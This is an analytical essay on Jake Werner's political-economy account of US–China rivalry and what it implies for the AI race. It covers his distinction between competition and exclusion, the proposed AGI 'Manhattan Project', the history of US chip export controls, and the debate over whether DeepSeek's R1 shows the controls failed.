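# Jake Werner on the US–China AI race and the case for cooperation

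## Who Jake Werner is and how he explains US–China rivalry

Jake Werner is a historian of modern China who directs the East Asia Program at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank in Washington. He argues that the United States and China became rivals because the world economy stopped growing fast and broadly enough for both to prosper. Leaders in each country now fear that the other's success will harm their own country, especially in a few advanced industries. Computing is one of them, so his argument about wages, investment and export markets also applies to the AI race.

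Werner earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago. According to his Quincy Institute biography, he held research fellowships at Chicago, East China Normal University in Shanghai, National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and Boston University's Global Development Policy Center before joining the institute. He also cofounded Justice Is Global, a grassroots group that campaigns to reform the world economy, and Critical China Scholars, a network of academics who teach the public about Chinese politics and society. He approaches US–China rivalry from the left and draws more on political economy than on military strategy.

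His employer, the Quincy Institute, is harder to place politically. It favours diplomacy and military restraint, and it looks for allies on both the right and the left. Werner wrote its July 2024 brief, *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, for left-wing readers, but in a note on the brief the institute said it was also trying to build a matching conservative case.

### From the 2008 crisis to a zero-sum contest

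In *Why Did the US-China Relationship Collapse, and Can It Be Repaired?*, a November 2022 essay in The Nation, Werner begins by rejecting two popular explanations. The first blames bad leaders, whether an ideological Xi Jinping or an erratic Donald Trump. He argues that the trends both men intensified were well under way before either took power. The second appeals to national character, claiming that an authoritarian China was always going to turn against the liberal order, or that a domineering America was always going to stifle a competitor. He objects that both kinds of explanation blame only one side, and that their defenders have to cherry-pick from a mixed record of four decades.

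For much of that time the two governments had shared goals. In the Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* (2023), Werner describes how they worked together to contain the Soviet Union, from Richard Nixon's overture to Beijing in 1971 until the end of the Cold War. Market-led globalisation developed within that partnership from the early 1980s, and leaders on both sides came to believe that their own country's growth depended on the other's. As late as 2014, with Xi already in office, the two governments worked together against Ebola in West Africa and struck the emissions deal that opened the way to the Paris Agreement.

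The financial crisis of 2008 ended the arrangement. Consumer demand dried up around the world. Higher wages could have replaced it, Werner argues, but in both countries inequality was extreme and workers had almost no bargaining power. Chinese and American companies were left fighting over a market that offered much less than before, above all in advanced technology. He traces the shortage of demand to two gaps, one between workers and business and the other between rich countries and poor ones, which received too little investment.

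In an interview with Wilson in *A Progressive China Policy* (2024), Werner listed the symptoms as stagnant growth, low productivity, and much less trade and foreign direct investment (companies' investment in businesses they own or control abroad) than in the 1990s. The remark about trade is imprecise, since trade growth has slowed but its volume is far higher than it was then.

A sluggish economy is politically dangerous because leaders need growth to keep their legitimacy. The Chinese Communist Party bases its right to rule on the claims that it ended a century of foreign domination and brought the nation development. When exports to rich countries stagnated after 2008, Chinese leaders saw no choice but to inflate a huge property bubble. The financial system came close to a serious crisis in 2015, and officials have struggled ever since to deflate the bubble slowly. They want high technology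 to replace property as a source of growth. Werner argues that American restrictions on advanced chip sales therefore threaten the only path to growth that Chinese leaders can see.

American leaders had similar troubles. The recovery after 2008 was slow, produced few good jobs and concentrated wealth at the top, while China, with a much larger stimulus, kept growing. By 2010 President Obama was already warning that the country could not stand by while China raced ahead in clean energy. In *An Alternative View of What's Next After the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Werner makes the harsher charge that, as populists gained ground in the 2010s, the foreign policy establishment steered popular anger towards China to save its own position. He offers little evidence there of what anyone intended, but his argument doesn't need it, because frightened officials would behave in much the same way as cynical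 ones.

The outcome is zero-sum competition, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Werner thinks the leaders have seen their situation more or less correctly, whereas many critics of a hard line on China treat zero-sum thinking as a mistake that better dialogue would clear up. After Xi met Joe Biden in Bali in 2022, Chinese officials announced that the world was big enough for both countries to prosper. Werner replied in The Nation that the problem was "precisely that this claim is untrue". He thinks governments could make it true by changing how the world economy grows, and he tries to explain how in his reform programme.

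Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the world economy has kept growing since 2008 and a growing total is not zero-sum. It is easier to defend for the few high-profit industries that both governments want, because market shares in an industry must add up to 100 per cent.

### How defensive steps become provocations

Scarcity alone would make both governments anxious, and Werner uses the security dilemma to explain how that anxiety escalates. In this standard idea from international relations, steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. He applies the term to the military build-up in Asia and describes the same cycle in trade and industry.

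His examples come from both countries. Obama's "pivot to Asia", a shift of American military and diplomatic attention towards the region, posed no immediate threat to China, yet many in Beijing took it as one. Chinese leaders saw their moves in the South China Sea as protection against an American attempt to cut off their trade. They intended the Belt and Road Initiative, a vast programme of lending and construction abroad, to absorb surplus production and secure raw materials. They subsidised high-profit industries to escape the middle-income trap, in which a developing country stalls before it becomes rich. American leaders feared that these policies would let Chinese companies dominate the industries of the future.

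Trump then started a trade war and a campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei's smartphone sales fell 80 percent between 2020 and 2021 after the United States restricted its purchases of chips and software. Chinese leaders concluded from this that Washington would not allow their country to grow rich.

Mistrust of this kind undermines even simple precautions. Werner told Wilson that American officials had long wanted a crisis-management system with China in case of an accident at sea or in the air. Chinese officials resisted because they suspected that such a system would lead the Americans to take bigger risks. Chinese officials had also proposed talks among the nuclear powers on a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and as far as Werner knew, the United States had not replied.

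The loop ran fastest in 2025. Werner recounts the events in *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), published in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft. Trump raised tariffs to 145%, and China cut off American access to rare earths, the elements manufacturers need for much high-tech and military equipment. Both sides then backed down. Five months later the US Commerce Department sharply widened its blacklist of Chinese companies, and Chinese officials hurriedly responded with much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi formalised a truce at a meeting in Busan, South Korea. Werner calls what followed a "balance of economic terror", and the present calm a "dangerous illusion".

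A reader could accept Werner's description of the spiral and still doubt that slow growth started it, because states have fallen into security dilemmas in good economic times as well as bad.

### Two status quo powers, one of them repressive

A status quo power wants to keep the international system broadly as it is, while a revisionist power wants to overturn it. In the Quincy Institute's *Common Good Diplomacy* (2023), Werner notes that American and Chinese officials accuse each other of wrecking an order both claim to defend. He takes this as a sign that both want the order to survive. China grew rich through open trade and peace among the great powers, and still depends on them. It has not fought a war since 1979. Chinese officials do want changes, such as more influence for developing countries at the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but Werner sees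 these as reforms to a system they want to keep.

Werner is still sharply critical of how the Party treats people. In the Quincy Institute brief for progressives, he calls the Chinese government "forthrightly autocratic" and holds it responsible for abuses that amount to crimes against humanity. He describes the mass internment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang "in concentration camps", and says that when most of the camps closed, the authorities moved an enormous number of inmates into ordinary prisons. He condemns the destruction of Hong Kong's limited democracy after the 2019 protests. He also faults China's conduct abroad, including militarised behaviour around Taiwan and on the Indian border, economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania, and excuses for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

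"Status quo" describes what a government wants from the international system, and a government can want stable trade while it locks up its own citizens. But Werner thinks foreign hostility and domestic repression reinforce each other, because hostility from abroad lets officials portray every domestic critic as a servant of the enemy.

The label "status quo power" fits China better on trade than on territory, because China presses claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. The American half of the claim has become less accurate, as Werner recognised. Werner (2025), *Could the US and China Conclude an Agreement Halting the Momentum*, still calls China "a cautious and conservative status quo power", but presents Trump, who was threatening to annex neighbours and dismantling the rules of trade, as attacking the order.

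### Two rival explanations

Many people in Washington have a simpler explanation, that Chinese leaders want to push the United States aside. The best-known statement of this view is Campbell and Ratner's *The China Reckoning* (2018). They wrote that decades of trade and diplomacy had failed to open China up, and that neither American military power nor regional balancing had stopped Beijing from "seeking to displace core components of the U.S.-led system". Both men later held senior posts on China policy under Biden.

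In *The Stealth Superpower* (2018), the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that Chinese officials spent decades playing down their country's power to reassure other countries. If she is right, the speeches about peaceful coexistence and open trade that Werner cites are very weak evidence. Werner partly concedes the point, writing "Talk is cheap", and relies instead on the record of actual cooperation, such as on Ebola and the Paris Agreement.

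In the Quincy Institute brief on exclusion, Werner replies directly that displacement is too simple a motive. He sees Chinese leaders pursuing several goals, including growth, the Party's legitimacy, international status and a vaguely defined mission of national revival. Others have also found no single, clear motive. Brookings (2019) brought together four foreign policy scholars, including Rush Doshi, who later wrote a book on China's "grand strategy to displace American order", and the summary of their discussion left Beijing's intentions "up for debate". Carnegie Endowment (2019) traced China's more aggressive behaviour to many causes, including the middle-income trap, the need to control a fast-changing society, and Party leaders' fear as autocratic governments fell in Europe and the Middle East. That fear owes little to slow growth and could easily have persisted even if the economy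 had boomed.

The displacement theory better explains Chinese behaviour that is bad for business, such as punishing trading partners and alarming neighbours who then move closer to Washington. Werner better explains why both countries turned to nationalism and state-led industry at about the same time, because a theory of Chinese ambition can treat the American turn only as a reaction.

The other main rival explanation concerns power rather than motive. It holds that the United States becomes more fearful as China gets stronger, whatever the state of the world economy. Stephen Walt, a leading scholar of this realist school, wrote a chapter for *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment's *Preface and Introduction* quotes his view that states "define and defend their interests differently as their relative power changes".

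The balance of power explains why the United States targeted China, which Werner's economic argument does not. Slow growth after 2008 squeezed exporters everywhere. German and Japanese companies also compete with American ones in advanced industries, but Washington has not tried to cut them off from chips. Werner himself uses a balance-of-power argument within his economic one when he says that American anxieties settled on China because no other country is both strong enough to limit American freedom of action and clearly independent of American control.

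Realists struggle to explain the timing of the US–China rivalry. John Mearsheimer, the best-known realist on China, thinks the United States should have begun containing China in the 1990s. The critic in Damage's *Contemporary US-China Relations* asks why, if states follow power, American leaders waited two decades. Mearsheimer answers that they sincerely believed trade would change China, but this means ideas overrode power for a whole generation. Werner's answer, that the elites of both countries were making money together, is less strained. A realist could still reply that China in 1995 was too weak to frighten anyone.

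The history since 2008 cannot show which account is right, because growth slowed, China closed much of the gap with the United States and Xi came to power, all within about five years. A broad recovery in world growth during which China kept gaining on the United States would test Werner's account against the realists', but this has not happened yet. In such a recovery, hostility should ease if Werner is right and get worse if the realists are right.

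Trump's second term is a harder test of Werner's explanation, since Werner credits him with dropping the attempts to rally rich countries against China and to block its technology. If fear were the main thing driving Chinese leaders, they should have relaxed a little when the pressure dropped. Yet analysts at Brookings find in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) that Chinese leaders still treat the competition as permanent and are buying time to build up their strength. Campbell, in a passage quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability*, attributes Xi's stance to confidence that the United States is in decline. The truce also seems to support the realists, because Chinese leverage over rare earths brought Trump back to negotiations without any improvement in the world economy.

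But the pressure has not dropped far. According to an analysis published by CIRSD, an international affairs centre, the two countries are still reducing their trade and investment ties despite friendlier diplomacy, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips in November. A frightened government would also try to buy time. A record of what Chinese leaders told one another before their most assertive moves would be better evidence, since it would show whether they sounded alarmed or confident, but the Party keeps those discussions secret.

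## Why he rejects the idea of an AI arms race

Werner objects to what he calls exclusion, not to rivalry between American and Chinese companies. Any case he has against an AI arms race depends on this distinction, which he set out in his Quincy Institute brief of September 2023. At the time, Biden's officials repeatedly said they wanted "competition, not conflict" with China.

### Competition and exclusion

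In Werner's account, competition connects two rivals in a shared space, such as a sport or a market, where each tries to beat the other and the loser can come back for a rematch. Exclusion is an attempt to push the rival out of that space so that it can no longer compete. He complains that American officials use the word "competition" for both, which lets them pass off any hostile measure as fair play and any Chinese retaliation as a refusal to compete. A company that competes for a market improves its own products, but one of the officials he quotes, Biden's commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, said the United States needed Europe's help to "slow down China's rate of innovation".

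Werner compares Coke and Pepsi with two Mexican drug cartels. All four want a bigger share of a market, but only the cartels kill for it. He argues that for competition to stay healthy, outside rules must limit what the rivals may do, and the system must also serve some common good that both of them want. He thinks the usual explanation, that the soft-drink companies respect norms and the cartels don't, just restates the puzzle. Of his two conditions, he thinks the common good matters more, but that Washington neglects it. A rival with a stake in the system has a reason to obey its rules and can see that the other side has one too. Without that assurance, each is tempted to strike first and justify it as defence.

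Werner allows that exclusion can work without ending in conflict if the rival is far weaker or has lost interest in the field. Neither is true of China, and leaders in both countries see the industries in question as the basis of future growth. He thinks Biden's officials meant to trap China in "permanent subordination", which its leaders could never accept, though he doesn't accuse them of trying to overthrow the Chinese government. He also expects exclusion to spread, because every restriction leaves loopholes that officials then want to close, much as an empire that conquers land to protect its border then has a new border to protect.

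Werner (2026), in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, adds a business case against exclusion, which he writes is "slowing US firms in the race to develop breakthrough products". So he does accept the idea of a race between companies. American companies that lose touch with China lose revenue from the world's second-largest economy, the pressure of strong rivals, and contact with engineers and suppliers they could learn from. He mentions Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who found test-driving cars in China "humbling".

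Werner's examples there are batteries, electric vehicles and robotics, and his reasons apply unevenly to AI. American AI companies already have strong rivals in one another. The point about learning from Chinese engineers fits better, because Chinese companies have let anyone download many of their best models. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects China to stop releasing its most powerful models this way.

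### What he has said about AI

Werner has said very little in public about AI, and none of his known statements directly addresses the AI race. His one known statement on governing AI appears in *Quincy researcher* (Dang, 2025), a short item in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He called it "very important" that the United States and China "work together to address some of the potential problems" with AI. Dang paraphrases him as also wanting a global framework to reduce the threats to humanity and to employment, and as believing that Chinese people have the same right as anyone to pursue growth through technology. China Daily has an obvious interest in that message, and the item gives no argument for it.

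Werner comes closest to addressing the AI arms race framing, the view that the two countries are in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them must win, in a passage about Eric Schmidt in the 2023 brief. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had told a House committee that America must keep its technological lead over China because "the future of free societies" was at stake. Werner presents this as typical of Washington, which he says sees China as the embodiment of every threat to America's future. He points out that Schmidt is a major investor in military AI and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in a footnote he cites an article on Schmidt's "push to profit from an AI cold war". These points don't rebut Schmidt's argument, since he could be right about China even though he invests in military AI.

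The question came up at a panel in May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, but the moderator put it to Werner's colleague Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science and technology. According to the transcript, Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), Simon thought the idea of a race was probably "a mistaken notion". He said that, unlike a marathon, which has a fixed finish line and a clear winner, AI has no agreed endpoint, the measures of progress keep changing, and more than two countries are involved. Werner spoke next, about the relationship as a whole. He said that if the two countries can't imagine succeeding in the same world, they end up in a zero-sum framework that leads "straight into conflict".

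### How his argument applies to an AI race

His general argument implies several objections to an AI race, but these are inferences and he has not spelled them out himself.

Werner's most direct reason concerns the security dilemma. AI is likely to make it worse, because foreign observers cannot easily tell a data centre that serves chatbots from one that serves an army. In 2023 Werner was already warning that people in each government increasingly saw every act by the other as part of a plot to dominate, a suspicion that becomes policy when a government declares an arms race.

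Racing would probably also push research and industry towards military uses. Werner calls the habit of treating more and more social questions as matters of national security "securitized thinking". He argues that it moves money and power to the people most inclined to see the world as zero-sum, whose careers then depend on expanding the policy of exclusion. In his 2026 note he adds that Americans who refuse to compete with China economically shift the rivalry towards military competition, where they think the United States is stronger. If officials fund AI mainly to beat China, they have good reason to put military uses first and keep the results secret.

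Work on shared dangers would suffer too. If every Chinese success is a threat, Werner writes, American leaders must want all Chinese initiatives to fail, "perhaps especially those that might seem positive". At the panel he described a foreign policy establishment convinced that "anything that China wants is probably bad for the United States". People who think this way would treat a Chinese proposal on AI safety as a trick. China has made such proposals. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collects Chinese officials' statements on the subject, including Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 call for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

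The Cold War counts against this last objection, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties during their arms race. Rivalry makes cooperation on shared dangers harder but doesn't rule it out.

### The proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The commission's own definition, as reported by the technology news site MeriTalk, goes further and describes systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted the Pentagon to help drive the project.

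The Reuters reporter Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would sign contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He argued briefly that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, so it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

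On the day the report came out, a freelance journalist called the commission's evidence for this "threadbare" in a newsletter article, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

Werner does not appear to have responded to the proposal. By his own test, it is less clearly objectionable than its name suggests. A programme that only funds American research takes nothing away from China, so it isn't exclusion. Werner also wants the American government to have an ambitious industrial policy, so he would have had little reason to object to a large public research fund.

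The commission's choice of the Manhattan Project as a model is harder to reconcile with Werner's argument. The original project was a secret wartime effort to build a weapon. A plan to "acquire" AGI before anyone else suggests a single, permanent winner, and the recommendation offers China no stake in the outcome. If Chinese leaders learned that advisers to Congress wanted the Pentagon to back a rush to build machines smarter than any human, they would have to consider a similar effort, and the commission could then have helped start a race it thought was already under way.

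American politicians have kept using the comparison. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a post reported in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin urged a similar approach in September 2025, according to her office's *Slotkin Lays Out New Vision for American National Security*. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, a June 2026 podcast episode, plays a clip of Doug Burgum, another member of Trump's cabinet, saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

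### The case for racing

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a much fuller argument than the commission's. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He warns that China is still in contention and that the survival of the free world depends on who develops superintelligence first.

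Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how ideas like these took hold among American officials after the release of ChatGPT. Many came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all of that is true, the United States has to stop China from building it first.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about lasting dominance. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for that, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years before the Soviet Union tested its own. Supporters of a race can reply that advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could help its owner build still more advanced AI and widen the lead. Nobody can rule that out, and the possibility alone could make a government afraid of coming second.

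Restraint is also risky for a country that tries it alone. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, China would take the lead. When neither government can check what the other is doing, each may decide to press on whatever the other does, even if both would rather slow down together. Werner proposes solving this kind of problem with a common good that gives both sides a reason to hold back. But a common good takes years to build, and supporters of a race think the United States doesn't have that much time.

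Their premise is also a problem for Werner's idea of healthy competition, which requires that the loser can try again. If the first country to build superintelligence gained permanent dominance, the other could not try again, whatever the rules. Both governments would then have a very strong reason to reach an agreement before either built it. But a government that doubted the other would keep the agreement would race, and Werner's distinction gives it little reason not to.

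AI also blurs the line between commercial rivalry, which Werner considers healthy, and military rivalry, which he does not. Unlike Coke or Pepsi, an AI model that wins customers may also help an army plan an attack. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two AI races with China and that the first is for commercial dominance, but he described that race as a contest for "an economic, military, and geopolitical edge".

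Transformer's history fits badly with Werner's view that the establishment turned on China to save its own position. One of the people it describes, Jason Matheny, worked for the commission that Schmidt chaired and had also done research at Oxford on risks that could end humanity. That suggests some of those involved were worried about AI itself, not only about China or their own standing.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

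Kuiken assumes that China is heading for AGI. Simon, who also teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Quincy panel that the two countries largely have different goals. He said Americans want to push the frontier of the technology, while the Chinese care more about using and spreading it as fast as they can. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds Chinese developers racing "along other axes of progress". In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kulacki (2025) also rejects the idea of a single race to superintelligence.

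China does have an official goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. But a country could lead the world in AI without building AGI, for instance by putting good models into more factories and hospitals than any other country.

Brookings attributes China's priorities partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If those constraints ease, Chinese developers may turn to the frontier, and they may already be getting close to it. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", but two months later Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals. If Chinese developers close their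 models, as Fedasiuk predicts, it could be a sign that Beijing has begun to treat the best ones as strategic assets, although companies that want to charge for their models would also close them.

Even hawkish accounts don't always describe a rush to build AGI. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb programme were the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned them. The United States could invest in both without declaring an arms race, and Werner would probably call that healthy competition.

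On this evidence, Chinese companies are competing hard near the frontier while the government puts practical use first. That falls short of a crash programme for AGI and supports Simon's view more than Kuiken's. But the original Manhattan Project was secret, so the lack of public signs of a Chinese equivalent is only weak evidence that none exists.

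## Chip export controls and the test of DeepSeek

Export controls on AI chips are the clearest case in this field of what Werner calls exclusion because, unlike public funding for American AI, they take something away from China. Developers train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that only a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies can build. The United States can therefore restrict China's access to both the chips and the machines.

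### How the controls have changed

In August 2022 Biden's officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. A former official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) said the plans were already well under way, but Chinese military exercises that month made them more urgent. Weeks later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the US to stay a couple of generations ahead, and called for "as large of a lead as possible".

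The full rules, which followed in October, restricted chips above a set level of performance, the machines for making advanced chips, and the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. Sheehan (2022) judged in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules were meant to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands later joined in.

Nvidia responded with a chip for the Chinese market, the H800, which stayed within the limit because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In late 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, tightened the limit to cover the H800. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country, a rule it had to restate in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip,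 the H20.

Trump has both loosened and tightened the controls. His officials blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In May 2025 they dropped a Biden rule that would have required licences for AI chips across much of the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a shift from Biden's fixed limit to a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia could sell China better chips as Huawei improved its own.

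The Bureau next loosened its policy on the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Until January 2026 it presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now decides case by case, and the seller must submit the chips to independent testing in the United States. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also caps shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers.

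In November 2026 the Bureau closed a large gap that had left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence if a data centre provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The licences for the H200 remain in place, so a Chinese company can still buy an H200 with a licence but can no longer freely rent a better chip in Malaysia.

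### Werner's objections

Werner's most detailed criticism of the controls is in the 2023 Quincy Institute brief on exclusion, where he calls them a "blockade" and perhaps the most provocative of Biden's measures against China. He objects especially that the limit did not loosen as the technology advanced, so it "tries to freeze China's semiconductor capacity in place". He cites Alan Estevez, the commerce official who drew up the controls, as saying that China was welcome to make the cheap chips that go into airbags but could not have the best ones. This is a clear example of the subordinate role that Werner says Chinese leaders can't accept.

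A year later, he wrote in the Quincy Institute brief for progressives that American policy was defending a "stranglehold on advanced technologies". He argued that each government was trying to become largely self-sufficient in advanced computing and other strategic industries because it feared the other would exploit its dependence.

The point about a frozen limit is now out of date, since Trump has let China buy better chips than Biden did. Werner anticipated this in April 2025, writing that Trump cared less than Biden about "strangling China's access to technology".

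Werner's prediction that exclusion would keep spreading as officials closed loopholes has held up better. Officials responded to the H800 with a tighter limit, to purchases by foreign subsidiaries with a rule on ownership, and to rented chips with the rule of November 2026. In September 2025 they also tried to close a loophole by extending the blacklist to affiliates of companies already on it. This set off China's rare earth controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the extension for a year.

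But that suspension, like the H20 and H200 sales, shows that officials can also reverse the process. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes Trump's softer approach to alarm over rare earths. If he is right, the US loosened the controls in response to Chinese retaliation rather than as part of the shared project Werner hopes for.

### Werner's three costs, applied to chips

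In a May 2026 note, Werner listed lost revenue, weaker competitive pressure and lost contact with Chinese know-how as the harms of exclusion to business. He does not mention chips there, so how well each harm applies to them can only be inferred.

The concern about lost revenue carries over best. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that overly broad controls would reduce American companies' sales abroad while doing little for American leadership in AI. But Nvidia loses less than it appears to as long as demand exceeds supply, because it can sell the same chips to other buyers. The January 2026 rule requires sellers to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Makers of chipmaking machines have more to lose, since China is one of their largest markets and few other buyers could replace it.

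The argument about competitive pressure is weaker. Werner worries that companies will grow complacent in a captive home market protected by tariffs. Export controls keep American chips out of China, but they don't keep Chinese chips out of the United States, and Nvidia still has strong American rivals. The controls instead shelter Huawei from American competition in China. When Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, defended H20 sales in 2025, Semafor quoted him as fearing that Chinese chipmakers would "jump ahead" because they had "a monopoly in the Chinese market".

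The third cost barely applies to chips. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that China was far ahead in electric vehicles and robotics but that semiconductors were "the big outlier". American chip designers have much less to learn from Chinese engineers than American carmakers do. American AI developers can study published Chinese models without doing business with their makers.

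Werner accepts some restrictions. He writes in the same note that the United States "can and should institutionalize prudent national security safeguards", and he complains that officials now impose bans without first trying to reduce the risk in other ways. The H200 licences, with their testing, customer checks and cap on volume, seem close to what he is asking for, though he hasn't said so.

### What DeepSeek spent

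DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers. A week after the release, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and technology shares were falling. The export controls seemed to have failed if a Chinese company could match American ones cheaply and with inferior chips.

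Werner does not appear to have commented publicly on DeepSeek. Two months later, in Beijing, he praised China's technological progress in general terms to China Daily and said the United States should leave more room for it.

Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that this figure is for a model DeepSeek released in December 2024. That model, V3, was the base for R1. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

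DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 H800s, which would mean a training run of about eight weeks. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* calculated that the company's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. It could not confirm the number of chips but found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. American authorities have investigated allegations that DeepSeek smuggled chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

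Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources are far higher. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including versions made for China, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not published accounts confirming this. Even if the true figure were half that, DeepSeek would still be a well-equipped company that completed one training run very cheaply.

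### Whether the controls helped or hurt it

One reading of R1 is that the export controls backfired. The Carnegie Endowment called DeepSeek's efficiency a likely side effect of the controls, and Brookings suggested that they might be accelerating Chinese progress. The mechanism is plausible, since an American company short of computing power can buy more chips, while DeepSeek's engineers had to rewrite low-level software to make up for the H800's slow connections.

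The controls probably weren't the only cause. Allen, a CSIS analyst who testified to the House science committee, traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, which had long worked on unusual ways to make its data centres faster and more efficient for trading.

The other reading is that the controls did hold DeepSeek back. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This was six months before R1, when he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Allen saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the claim that top AI models no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. A developer that uses chips more efficiently still benefits from having more of them.

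Both readings can be true, because engineers who are short of chips can learn to use them more efficiently and still be worse off than if they had enough. R1 is also weak evidence about the later, tighter rules, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023.

R1 is a poor example of self-sufficiency for Werner's argument because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. It may also have relied on American models. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique known as distillation. R1 fits Werner's account of escalation better. Three months after its release, the United States blocked the H20 chip, which the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* had urged officials to restrict.

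### The evidence by late 2026

R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Four years of controls have not produced a wide gap in model quality, but China hasn't closed it. Distillation could be hiding part of the controls' effect, since it lets a company with fewer chips copy some of what a better-equipped company's models can do.

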